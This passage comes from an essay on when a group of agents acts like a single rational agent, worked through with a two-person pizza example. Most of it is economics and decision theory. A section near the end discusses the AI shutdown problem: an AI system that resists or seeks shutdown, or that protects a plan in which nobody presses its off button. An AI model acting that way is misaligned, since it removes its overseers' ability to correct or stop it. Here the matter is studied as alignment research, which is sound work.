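The pair has the same goods in both rows. But if a merchant offers a few grams of pepperoni for 1.3 grams of anchovies each, both men refuse when their incomes are equal, and both are willing to trade when John has three-quarters of the income. A representative agent with a kilo of each topping would have to value pepperoni at one rate or the other. A kink in its utility function at exactly that stock would make a range of rates fit, but the same problem would arise at every other stock, and a well-behaved utility function can't have kinks everywhere. So this pair has no representative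 agent. The distribution of wealth is the hidden variable here, as in Wentworth's financial markets.

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand does not depend on how income is divided. At any given prices, each person's spending on each good must rise linearly with income, with the same slope for everyone. Everyone then spends an extra dollar in the same way, though the rest of their spending may differ. The highest utility person i can reach with income m at prices p must take the form a_i(p) + b(p)m, where a_i can differ from person to person but b cannot.

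John and David don't meet this condition. John spends 75 cents of an extra dollar on pepperoni and David spends 25, so moving a dollar from David to John raises spending on pepperoni by 50 cents. They would meet it if both had John's tastes, and pepperoni would then always cost three times as much as anchovies, however they divided the income. The condition also holds if everyone spends all additional income on the same good, such as money kept for other purposes. There is little reason to expect a real group to fit either of these special cases.

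A weaker claim does hold for John and David. If John's share of income is always one-half, the pair always spends half its income on pepperoni, as a single shopper with the utility function x^0.5 × y^0.5 would. If his share is always three-quarters, the pair spends as a shopper with the utility function x^0.625 × y^0.375 would. So the pair has a representative agent for any fixed division of income, but a different one for each division.

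An observer can still choose some measure of how well a group is doing. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) discuss how to design large systems of interacting programs that together score well on a given "world utility". They compare these systems with capitalist economies, which have no such function of their own. We could define a country's world utility as its average gross domestic product, but we would be imposing that measure from outside the economy. They also point out that using money might improve one such measure while making another worse. If the measures can disagree like this, a high score on one doesn't show that the economy was aiming at it.

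### Weights found afterwards

For any efficient outcome, we can usually find a weighted sum of the members' utilities that it maximises. We can plot every pair of utilities that John and David could reach on a graph, with John's utility on the horizontal axis and David's on the vertical. We assume that the region these points form is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region is convex if they can draw lots between any two outcomes, because the expected utilities then lie on the line between those outcomes' points.

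Now take an efficient point on the edge of the marked region. All the points that would be better for both men lie above it and to its right, and none of them is in the marked region. These points also form a convex region, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. (With three members the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.) The line passes through the efficient point, and every outcome the men can reach lies on or below it. Its slope gives the welfare weights, the numbers by which we multiply the utilities before adding them. No reachable outcome has a higher weighted sum than the efficient point. Neither weight can be negative, because a line that sloped upwards would cut through the region of better points.

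For the even division of the toppings, the two weights are equal. For the division where John has three-quarters of the income, John's utility must count about 1.29 times as much as David's. But we could find weights for any other efficient division too, so if we know that the pair "maximises a weighted sum", we know only that it ended at an efficient point. Like the stone whose behaviour is optimal under a constant utility function, the pair would have passed the test whichever efficient outcome it chose.

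If the weights stay fixed when circumstances change, we can use them to make predictions. Suppose we see the even division, infer equal weights, and then give the pair another kilo of pepperoni. The division with the largest sum now gives John 1,875 grams of pepperoni and 625 grams of anchovies, and leaves David with 125 and 375. David would have half of what he had before of both toppings, although the pair as a whole is richer. With more pepperoni, John gets more utility from extra anchovies, so giving him more of them raises the sum. If David has a veto, he will refuse, so the prediction is false for a group of this kind. Economists have run similar tests on real households.

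Edgeworth wanted to fix the weights beforehand. According to HET Website's *Determinacy Restored*, he thought that traders who could not tell where their bargaining would end would choose, or at least ought to choose, the point with the greatest total utility. With a kilo of each topping, that point is the even division, and both men might well settle for it. Once the extra kilo is added, David has a strong reason not to. Peter Newman, a historian of economics, concluded that Edgeworth's attempt "cannot be judged a success".

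In one of Uzawa's examples, the traders use fixed weights, which Negishi interprets as an index of each trader's bargaining power. At each moment, they move towards the division with the largest weighted sum of utilities among those that are affordable at the current prices and leave nobody worse off. The final division still need not maximise this sum over everything the traders could reach, because nobody accepts a loss along the way. To predict the outcome, an observer would need to know the starting point and the prices as well as the weights.

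### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave conditions under which one set of weights governs all of a group's comparisons. Each member must rank lotteries by expected utility, using the same probabilities as the others. The group must also have a complete ranking of lotteries and rank them by the expected value of a utility function of its own. Finally, if every member considers two lotteries equally good, the group must do so too. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

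group utility = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

To guarantee that we can choose non-negative weights, we need to strengthen the last condition so that whenever every member considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too.

The proof first shows that the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the group. The proof then considers a coin toss between two options. Each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between his utilities for the options, and the same is true of the group's. The same holds for any odds, with the utilities weighted accordingly, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

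Harsanyi's theorem is a much stronger result than finding weights for one outcome at a time, but it requires a group that already ranks lotteries as a single rational person would. If such a group also respects unanimity, the theorem establishes what it must maximise. A pair with vetoes has no complete ranking, so the theorem does not apply to it. Nor can the theorem show that an actual group ranks lotteries in this way, which is most of what we wanted to know.

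The theorem also does not determine the sizes of the weights. If we double all of John's utilities, his choices stay the same, but we must halve his weight to keep the group's ranking the same. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until someone decides how to compare a unit of John's utility with a unit of David's. The assumption of shared probabilities also matters, because members who disagree about the odds can unanimously favour a bet for opposite reasons.

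Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the theorem still holds approximately when a group violates unanimity slightly, as real groups sometimes do. Suppose the group's utilities run from 0 to 100, and the group sometimes prefers one option to another that every member likes at least as much, but never by more than 4 points. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, stays within 2 points of the group's utility for every option. In general, the gap is at most half the largest violation. This guarantee is only informative if the violations are small relative to the scale. If they could be as large as 100 points, a constant utility of 50 would satisfy it, with no weight on any member. Nascimento also keeps the more doubtful premise, that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility.

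The members of a group may have gaps in their own preferences too. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, considers people whose choices vary with their circumstances, such as what they own. He treats such a person as a committee with one member for each set of circumstances, each holding a veto. Suppose John will buy a little pepperoni only if it costs less than 0.8 grams of anchovies per gram, and will sell it only for more than 1.4. David's limits are 0.9 and 1.2. No price suits both a buyer and a seller, so their current division is efficient. If we move a few grams from one man to the other, the limits will probably shift only slightly, so the new division will be efficient as well. Mandler shows that the efficient divisions can fill much of the range of possible divisions, and sometimes all of it.

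In such a society, efficiency rules out very little, but a planner who adds utilities can narrow the options much further. Mandler's planner compares how much different people gain from food, or from health care, without deciding how any one person should weigh food against health care. If the benefit of each group of goods doesn't depend on the others, and extra amounts bring diminishing benefits, there is a single best division. To find it, the planner still has to judge whose gain is larger, which the members have not done themselves. When people's preferences have only small gaps, the chosen division may not be efficient by those preferences.

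### Kinks, flat stretches and very small weights

Even if a group maximises a weighted sum, its choice may not reveal the weights. In the shared pizza example, with sausage off the menu, pepperoni gives John 3 and David 2, while anchovy gives John 1 and David 3. If the men can also draw lots, the Pareto frontier is a straight line between these two points, with a corner at each end.

Pepperoni has the larger weighted sum whenever David's weight is less than twice John's, so a group that chooses it might weight them equally or count John ten times as much as David. If David's weight is more than twice John's, anchovy has the larger sum. At exactly twice, both pizzas and every lottery between them have the same sum, so we could not predict the group's choice from the weights. A slight change in the weights may have no effect at a corner, but it may move the group from one end of a flat stretch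 to the other.

Another difficulty concerns weights of zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that we can again describe with a kilo of each topping. John's utility is the number of kilos of pepperoni he has. David's utility is the square root of his kilos of pepperoni, plus his kilos of anchovies. Giving John all the pepperoni and David all the anchovies is efficient, since any change would make one of them worse off.

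No positive weights lead to this division. The first gram of pepperoni raises David's utility so steeply that it is worth giving him some, however small his positive weight. If his weight is w times John's, the best amount to give him is w²/4 kilos. With w equal to 0.1, this is 2.5 grams. The amount is zero only if his weight is zero, but then the sum is just as high when somebody throws the anchovies away, which is inefficient.

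Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. In the first round, the group maximises John's utility alone, which gives him all the pepperoni. In the second, it considers only the outcomes that tied for first place and maximises a sum that also includes David's utility, which gives him all the anchovies. In general, each round includes the utilities of everyone from the previous round and at least one new person, until the whole group is included. When the set of possible utilities is convex and contains its boundary, an outcome is efficient exactly when it remains after some series of such rounds. The group never needs more rounds than it has members.

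The published version, *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2024), expresses the same idea with hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction. David's weight is then infinitely small but not zero. Letting an ordinary weight shrink towards zero and taking the limit also works for two people, but with three or more the limit can be an outcome where somebody could gain without anyone else losing.

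The rounds resemble the way some institutions share out scarce things. *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* mentions campus housing at Columbia University, where groups of students choose suites in turn and presumably then negotiate over the rooms. If we know the order of the groups in advance, we can predict something about who gets what. But if we work out the rounds from the final allocation, they face the same objection as weights found afterwards. The result covers every efficient outcome, so no efficient outcome can count against it.

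### Adding utilities or multiplying them

A group can also multiply its members' utilities. In 1950 the mathematician J. F. Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains. Each bargainer's gain is his utility from the agreement minus his utility without one. Nash derived this rule from several conditions, including efficiency and equal treatment of bargainers in symmetrical positions. Doubling all of John's utilities doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged, so the rule doesn't require comparing John's units with David's.

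The weighted geometric mean gives people different amounts of influence by raising each gain to a power before multiplying, with powers that add up to 1. As with sums, we can find powers that fit an efficient outcome once we know the outcome. Che and colleagues show how to convert the weights in a sum into these powers when one round of weights is enough and everybody would get zero without an agreement. Each person's power is his weight times his utility, divided by the group's total of these products. When John had three-quarters of the income, his weight was 1.29 and his utility 0.777, so his product was about 1. David's weight was 1 and his utility 0.334, so his product was about a third. Their powers are therefore 3/4 and 1/4, the same as their shares of income.

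The match with income follows from the utility functions we chose, under which twice as much of everything gives twice the utility. So if John and David always maximised a product with fixed powers, their shares of income would also stay fixed, and the pair would have a representative agent. With equal powers, the extra kilo of pepperoni would leave John with 1,500 grams and David with 500, and they would keep the anchovies they had. David's utility would rise from 0.57 to 0.68, whereas maximising the equally weighted sum would have cut it to 0.28. An observer who saw only the even division could not tell which rule the pair was following, but could tell from how they responded to the extra kilo.

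The two rules also differ in how they treat chance. Suppose there is one indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other man. A fair coin toss gives each man an expected utility of 0.5. The sum of expected utilities is 1 whether the group tosses the coin or gives the prize to either man, so a group that maximises the sum is indifferent between these options. The product is 0 if either man gets the prize for certain and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the toss, so a group that maximises the product strictly prefers the toss.

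This breaks the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change how they compare. By the product rule, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, since both have a product of 0. If each is mixed half and half with (1, 0), the first mixture is still (1, 0), with a product of 0, but the second is the coin toss, with a product of 0.25. No single utility function over final outcomes can produce this preference, because the expected utility of a toss between two equally good outcomes equals that of either outcome. The violation arises because the group averages each member's utility before multiplying. If it took the product in each final outcome and then averaged, it would get 0 for the toss as well and would satisfy the axiom.

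Many people see this as an argument for the product. If John's weight in the sum is 0.51 and David's is 0.49, John gets the prize for certain, and a tiny change in the weights would give it to David. If the product uses 0.51 and 0.49 as powers, John gets a 51% chance. David seems to have little reason to voluntarily join a group that uses the sum with those weights if only this prize is at stake. But the product rule creates a problem once the coin has landed. If John wins, the group is at (1, 0), which it considers worse than another toss, so it will want to keep tossing unless it can commit to the result.

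The sum also looks better when there are many decisions to make. Suppose that on half of all evenings the kitchen can make either three portions for John or two for David, and on the other half either two for John or three for David. Each man's utility is the number of portions he gets. If the pair maximises the sum every evening, the man who can have three portions gets all of them, and each man averages 1.5. If it maximises the product every evening, it divides the kitchen's time equally between them, and each man averages only 1.25. The pair could avoid this loss by maximising the product over its plan for all the evenings together, which would give the same plan as maximising the sum. The plan that maximises the product therefore depends on which decisions the group treats as one, and John and David would have to agree on that as well.

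### Is a fair toss better than no toss?

The economist Peter Diamond used a case like the single prize to criticise Harsanyi in 1967. He thought society should prefer the coin toss to giving John the prize outright, since the toss gives David a chance as well. Diamond was willing to accept the independence axiom for an individual's choices but objected to imposing it on a group, where it matters how the benefits and the chances of getting them are distributed. If he is right, one of Harsanyi's premises is false for any group that cares about fairness in this way, and the group's preferences need not reduce to a weighted sum.

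Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, by which he meant the axioms behind expected utility. He argued that if it is unreasonable for a person to violate the axioms when only his own interests are at stake, it is at least as unreasonable when he is deciding for others. On this view, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both of them, however attractive it looks.

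This doesn't fully answer Diamond's point, because he denied that losing a fair toss and never having had a chance are equivalent for David. A defender of Harsanyi can agree with Diamond and include the procedure in the description of each outcome. Suppose each man gets an extra 0.1 from knowing the procedure was fair, whoever wins. The toss then gives each of them an expected utility of 0.6, and the sum is 1.2 instead of 1. The group can prefer the toss without violating any axiom, because "John gets the prize after a toss" and "John simply gets the prize" are now different outcomes.

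Like the split between the traveller's two New Yorks, this split needs separate evidence, such as David being willing to give up some of his anchovies to have the toss held. But he might want only the prize and not care about the procedure. Diamond could still say that the toss is fairer, and adding up what the two men want would then not capture that difference in fairness.

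## Would the members do better by agreeing on one shared ranking?

A random draw can also decide who gives way before the members have to choose a particular pizza. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that John and David should use such a draw and give up some of their vetoes in advance. When Wentworth defended preferences with gaps in 2019, he assumed that members only trade. The AI researcher Nate Soares pointed out that they could also sign contracts, which would fill the gaps. Wentworth and David Lorell, the David of the example, then worked out how the idea applies to the shared pizza.

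In the simplest contract, John stops vetoing switches from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing switches from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely evenings. The table shows how many evenings end with each pizza, and each man's total utility over all 64.

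| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 207 | 207 |
| Both always waive | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 214 | 208 |
| John always waives, David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 210 | 210 |
| The pair follows John's ranking | 7 | 19 | 1 | 37 | 220 | 196 |
| The pair follows David's ranking | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 190 | 220 |

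If both men always waive their vetoes, both do better on average than if they keep them. The final pizza changes on only eight evenings. On three of them, mushroom comes first and anchovy later, and they end with anchovy instead of mushroom. David gains 2 and John loses 1. On the other five, anchovy comes first and pepperoni later, and they end with pepperoni instead of anchovy. John gains 2 and David loses 1. They never both gain on the same evening, but each gains on average because he loses 1 on some evenings and gains 2 on others.

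David's gain depends on how much he likes anchovy, not just on where he ranks it. If anchovy were worth 3.8 to him instead of 3, he would lose 1.8 on five evenings and gain 2.8 on three, so the contract would leave him worse off.

*Why Not Subagents?* solves this by adding a lottery. When the two men sign, a single draw decides whether David waives his veto for the whole evening, which he does with probability 2/3. John always waives his. Anchovy and sausage remain exactly as likely as they were without a contract, while a probability of 3/64 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain however strongly they feel about anchovy. Each man's expected utility rises from 207/64 to 210/64, a small improvement on a scale from 0 to 4.

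The general argument applies to any strongly incomplete preferences. Suppose the group prefers B to A and does not rank C against either. Let p be the probability that the contract makes the group prefer C to A, and q the probability that it makes the group prefer B to C. Raising p makes C a more frequent outcome, and raising q makes it less frequent.

We start with both probabilities at 1. If C is now rarer than it was without a contract, we keep p at 1 and lower q. By the time q reaches 0, C must be at least as frequent as it was originally. The frequency changes continuously, so by the intermediate value theorem some q restores the original frequency exactly. If C is too common at the start, we keep q at 1 and lower p instead. For the pizzas, when p is 1, anchovy is the outcome on 13 − 6q evenings out of 64. This rises from 7 at q = 1 to 13 at q = 0, and equals the original 9 at q = 2/3.

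The gain is strict only if the relevant offers can occur. Shifting probability from A to B must also not worsen the outcomes the group can reach afterwards. It doesn't here, because the pair accepts sausage whatever it has.

After the draw, the pair has a utility function. If David has waived his veto, the ranking is complete. If he has kept it, pepperoni and anchovy are still unranked, but both now beat mushroom, so the utility function can give them the same value. The whole plan, including the draw, maximises John's utility plus twice David's, the weights at which pepperoni and anchovy tie.

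*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a group that has them can always gain by signing another contract. The group may need to sign new contracts quite often. For example, if the kitchen starts offering pepperoni with olives on an evening when David has kept his veto, the pair's preferences become strongly incomplete again.

### What the contract takes for granted

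The men plan for the whole evening when they sign, but ignore later offers while they trade. The essay acknowledges this is odd, and suggests it fits cases where a designer or evolution sets the preferences of a short-sighted system. It also says the argument should mostly carry over to members who always look ahead, if we value each pizza by what it is likely to lead to.

In this example, foresight can remove the need for a contract or increase it, depending on how David breaks a tie. Suppose each man vetoes an offer whenever he would rather wait. Early in the evening, David then refuses to swap cheese for mushroom, and John refuses to swap it for anchovy. David is indifferent between early pepperoni and waiting. If he accepts early pepperoni, John's total is 217 and David's is 202. No contract can then help both, because the pair is already maximising a sum that counts John's utility twice.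 If David refuses it, both totals are 202, which is worse than the short-sighted pair's 207, and a contract would help both men.

The probability of 2/3 is also right only if all four pizzas are equally likely. If the kitchen has run out of mushroom and neither man knows, John never has to keep his promise but David still does. David then averages 2/27 less than he would without a contract, and John 4/27 more. If the men disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probability that suits them both, although they could bet with each other.

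They must also agree on which contract to sign. If David waives with probability q, John's total is 202 + 12q and David's is 214 − 6q. Both gain whenever q is above 5/12. John wants q to be 1, and David wants it as close to 5/12 as possible. Splitting the gain equally gives 2/3, and maximising the product of their gains, as Nash proposed, gives 19/24. If each man insists on his favourite, each stays at 207. *Why Not Subagents?* says that bargaining must break down for a group to end up with a dominated arrangement, meaning one that some alternative would improve on for its members. But real bargaining often breaks down, so this is a large exception.

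The essay also challenges economists who say that real markets have no representative agent to explain why they haven't got rich. If a market's preferences have gaps, someone could arrange contracts that fill them and keep a share of the gains. The essay's explanation is that most of the work would be in designing the contracts and making their benefits obvious to ordinary people. So a gap can last if filling it costs more than the gains. For example, John and David would each gain 3/64 of a unit from their lottery, so they wouldn't hire a broker who charged each of them more than that.

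Members who share a utility function but act separately may still look irrational individually. *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* considers two traders who pool their returns and want the highest expected logarithm of their total wealth, but choose trades separately by the same method. Suppose they start with equal amounts, and each can either do nothing or take an independent gamble that is equally likely to multiply his wealth by 4 or cut it to a twentieth. If both gamble, the expected logarithm falls by about 0.05, so they would rather both do nothing. But if each tosses his own coin to decide whether to gamble, the expected logarithm rises by about 0.06, because they are less likely to both lose most of their wealth. Each trader therefore prefers a mixture of the two options to either option alone, which nobody maximising expected utility over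 his own returns would do.

### Avoiding bad sequences without filling the gaps

The opposing case comes mostly from work on individuals. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argued that decision theory should be revised to cover people with gaps in their preferences, because these gaps are very common in ordinary life and anyone who has them is irrational under the standard theory.

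Agents with gaps in their preferences are usually called irrational because the gaps can leave them worse off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a money pump that Gustafsson published in 2022 as the most extensive version of this argument. Imagine a diner who prefers pepperoni pizza with olives to plain pepperoni, but has no preference between either of them and anchovy. She has pepperoni with olives and swaps it for anchovy, since she has nothing against doing so. She then swaps the anchovy for plain pepperoni for the same reason, and ends up with a pizza she likes less than the one she started with.

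John and David would not lose their olives, because they refuse both swaps. But they can miss a gain. Suppose they have mushroom, and the waiter offers only to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom even though they both prefer pepperoni.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley blames both losses on the rule for choosing rather than on the gaps. He proposes that a chooser should never make a sequence of swaps if another available sequence would end with something at least as good on all of her scales and better on at least one. She can choose any of the remaining sequences. Under this rule, the diner who gave up pepperoni with olives will not accept plain pepperoni later. A diner who has mushroom and knows that both swaps are available will take at least the first, so she will not end up with mushroom.

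*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) makes this precise. A chooser is unexploitable if her preferences can never force her into a sure loss. She is opportunistic if she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. John and David's veto rule makes them unexploitable, but the mushroom example shows that they are not opportunistic.

Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the chooser considers only the plans that are acceptable to her now. She may pick any of these that no other plan among them strictly beat at an earlier point. The rule only breaks ties, so it never requires her to choose something she likes less.

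Petersen tests the rule on three ways of planning. A naive chooser makes a new plan at every step. A sophisticated one works backwards from the last decision and drops plans she would later abandon. A resolute one adopts a plan and sticks to it. With this rule all three are opportunistic, even when uncertain about what will happen. The proof for naive choosers under uncertainty assumes that an event's probability doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it, an assumption the proof for sophisticated choosers doesn't need. The rule matters most for sophisticated choosers, who can still miss sure gains with a standard method of breaking ties.

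In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley turned these ideas into a dilemma. A chooser who can see the available sequences can avoid the bad ones without changing her preferences, while one who can't see them won't know she missed anything, so she has no reason to change her preferences either. Wentworth replied that the real problem is the case in between, where the chooser thinks about the future but doesn't know which offers will come. Thornley answered that she can then compare lotteries instead of pizzas, and avoid any lottery she likes less than another she could have.

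He also argued that filling a gap doesn't always help. Suppose a diner has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy. On half of all evenings, if she takes anchovy, she can later swap it for pepperoni with olives. On the other half, if she takes pepperoni, she can later swap it for anchovy with olives. She can't tell which kind of evening it is. If she always takes pepperoni, half the time she ends up with a plain pepperoni pizza when she could have had one with olives. If she always takes anchovy, the same happens with anchovy half the time. Tossing a coin is no better or worse. A fixed ranking helps her only if she has some idea which kind of evening is more likely.

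Wentworth's argument still works for a designer who knows roughly what a short-sighted system will face and can set its preferences beforehand. Thornley accepts this, but it doesn't follow that a system that can plan for itself must fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid losses.

### Does choosing a plan complete the ranking?

Wentworth's main reply to Petersen was that such a chooser still fills the gaps in her ranking, and the rule just makes her do it at the start. She picks one plan then, and afterwards behaves as if she had a complete ranking that favoured it.

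Petersen agrees that we can predict what she will do once we know her plan, but he doesn't agree that her preferences have changed. His example is a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When it starts walking towards the hay, we know where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Whether her preferences have changed matters when we predict later choices. A diner with a gap who picks anchovy today may pick plain pepperoni tomorrow, even if the anchovy then comes with olives.

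The case is harder when options appear that she had never considered. Petersen shows that her earlier choices can then dictate her choice between unranked options, but only to a limited extent. Suppose we can sort all the options into classes so that she can compare any two in the same class and no two from different classes. If her preferences are also transitive and chance plays no role, she always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. With only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy on the menu, there are two classes, and she remains free to choose between pepperoni and anchovy. But the guarantee doesn't cover the full menu, because she can compare sausage with both pepperoni and anchovy but can't compare pepperoni with anchovy.

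The dispute became important because of Thornley's work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful AI system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. A system with complete preferences can be neutral between a long run and a short run only if it ranks them exactly equally, and then any slight improvement to either gives it a reason to interfere. If the system instead has a preference gap, meaning it neither prefers one run nor ranks them equally, a small improvement need not create a preference. Wentworth asked whether the gap would affect the system's behavior, since a system that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then protect that plan. Petersen replied that his rule is only one part of Thornley's proposal, which has further requirements meant to prevent this.

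*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues tried to train such gaps into AI agents. The agents move around small grid worlds collecting coins, and can press buttons that make the game last longer. They are meant to have preferences only between histories of the same length, and the reward encourages them to make every available length equally likely. The researchers also measure how well the agents collect coins, given each length. The agents are meant to choose between lengths at random, whereas John and David always keep what they have when two options are unranked.

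This kind of training creates the gap, but a more capable system might later be able to change its own preferences, and Thornley concedes that it might have no reason to keep the gap. A system that prefers x to y has a reason not to let that preference be reversed, because the reversal would lead it to make choices it now dislikes. If it has no preference between them, acquiring one would not lead to a choice between x and y that it now dislikes. Thornley has suggested training the system to value its current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

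Others object to forcing a ranking at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that we must abandon completeness when utilities compete. It criticises developers who collect preferences for training AI systems by making people always pick one of two alternatives, even when they can't compare them. This may make a perfectly rational person look less than fully rational. If a researcher made John and David choose between anchovy and pepperoni every time, their answers would produce a ranking they never agreed on.

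### When breaking a tie means overruling a member

Thornley and Petersen write about a single chooser, but we can ask what their results imply for a pair. Suppose we treat John and David as one chooser who prefers one plan to another if it gives at least one man a higher expected utility and neither a lower one. Over the 64 evenings, keeping both vetoes gives each man 207, while always waiving them would give the men 214 and 208. Keeping both vetoes is therefore a dominated plan, and a chooser who followed Petersen's rule would not adopt it.

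But she might adopt David's ranking. The resulting plan gives David 220, the most any plan can give him, so it isn't dominated and the rule allows it. John would get 190, 17 less than he got with his veto. Avoiding dominated plans therefore guarantees an efficient plan, but not the gain that the contract gives both men. This may not matter to a single chooser, because she has no preference between 190 and 220 on her two scales and 207 on both. But John prefers 207 to 190, so he would refuse to sign. To secure a gain for both, the pair must compare each plan with what they would get if they kept their vetoes, and adopt only one that leaves both better off.

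The men face another difficulty once they have a plan. Suppose again that the waiter will swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. For a single chooser, making both swaps is easy. When she has anchovy and the waiter offers pepperoni, she has no preference between them, so she can follow her earlier plan. As Thornley points out, she never has to act against a preference.

When John and David reach the same point, David strictly prefers to keep the anchovy. What looks like a tie for the pair is a disagreement between its members, and breaking it means overruling one of them. If David still has his veto, he will use it. John can see this coming, so he vetoes the first swap, and they keep the mushroom.

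Swapping mushroom for pepperoni by way of anchovy is a Pareto improvement if we compare only the first and last pizzas. Neither step is one by itself, because the first harms John and the second harms David. Signing the contract likewise raises both men's expected utility, but on each of the eight evenings where always waiving changes the final pizza, one man would be better off if they had kept their vetoes. If the pair takes only steps that harm neither man, they can agree to such a plan, but they can't carry it out unless the agreement still binds them after one of them comes to regret it.

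## What must the members believe and know in common?

Two people who disagree about the future may both want to sign an agreement that one of them is bound to regret. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of two people, again called John and David here, who are about to receive a cake and own a robot that will divide it. Each has a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none, whatever its colour. John is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and David is 90% sure that it will be green.

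If the robot always halves the cake, each man gets 20. Suppose they tell it to give the whole cake to John if it is red and to David if it is green. Each man then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by his own beliefs, so both prefer this plan, although one of them will get nothing.

A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities would never carry out this plan. The colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to either man, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. If the weights add up to 1, the robot halves the cake when both are between one-third and two-thirds, and gives one man all of it when his weight is above two-thirds. When his weight is exactly two-thirds, both choices give the same sum, so the robot could let the colour decide, but the other man would still never get more than half.

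### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch and Russell consider a robot whose plan serves several people, called principals, with different beliefs. They prove that the plan is efficient exactly when, for some set of starting weights, the robot chooses each step as follows. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the robot has seen so far. It then maximises the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs.

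The reason is fairly simple. The robot can draw lots between plans, so an efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of what the two men expect from it. We can split John's expectation into a part for red cakes and a part for green ones:

John's expected utility = P(red) × (his utility if red) + P(green) × (his utility if green)

The probabilities here are John's, and David's expectation splits in the same way with his own. What the robot does with a red cake affects only the red part of each man's expectation, where his utility is multiplied by his weight and by his probability of red. So once the robot sees a red cake, these products are the weights on the two men's utilities.

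Suppose the men start with equal weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. John's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and David's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving John the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to David scores 3. If the robot later sees something that David had thought twice as likely as John did, the ratio of John's weight to David's falls from 9:1 to 9:2, and John's weight drops to about 0.82.

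Small disagreements may shift the weights without changing the decision. If each man were only 60% sure of his colour, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still halve the cake. A bet would give each man an expected utility of only 18.

This pair does not behave like one expected-utility maximiser with fixed goals and a single set of probabilities. Someone who cared only about who gets the cake would ignore its colour, whatever he believed about it. The pair would fit the description if its goal included the colour, so that it wanted John to eat red cakes and David to eat green ones, but neither man wants that, and the plan itself is the only evidence that the pair does.

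*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a longer version of the same work, describes another single chooser that would act the same way. This chooser believes that somebody has tossed a hidden coin. If it landed heads, John is right about how the world works and only his utility matters, and if it landed tails, the same is true of David. When the chooser sees a red cake, it uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability of heads. Critch calls the coin a fiction because it links what is true to what ought to be done, although John's being right about the cake doesn't make his appetite more important. If the men had the same beliefs, the weights would stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

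The theorem assumes that the men have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, which means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. They must also have stopped changing their own beliefs in response to each other's. Otherwise, John might take David's confidence in a green cake as a sign that David had seen something. Critch suggests that John might then give up some of his weight in exchange for David's information.

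The weights can also give people a reason to lie about their beliefs. Suppose David thinks red is 85% likely. If he says so, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If he claims red is only 50% likely, the robot still halves a red cake but gives him all of a green one. His expected utility rises from 20 to 21.5, and John's falls from 20 to 18.

### A single opinion for the group

A group could instead settle on one probability and one set of values, and then maximise expected utility, but there are limits on how it can combine its members' beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their beliefs only from their members' beliefs, and their values only from their members' values. They proved that if such a group must also adopt any belief its members share, and always make efficient decisions, it has to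 take one member's beliefs and ignore everybody else's. In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin reached a similar result for groups that maximise expected utility, as their members do.

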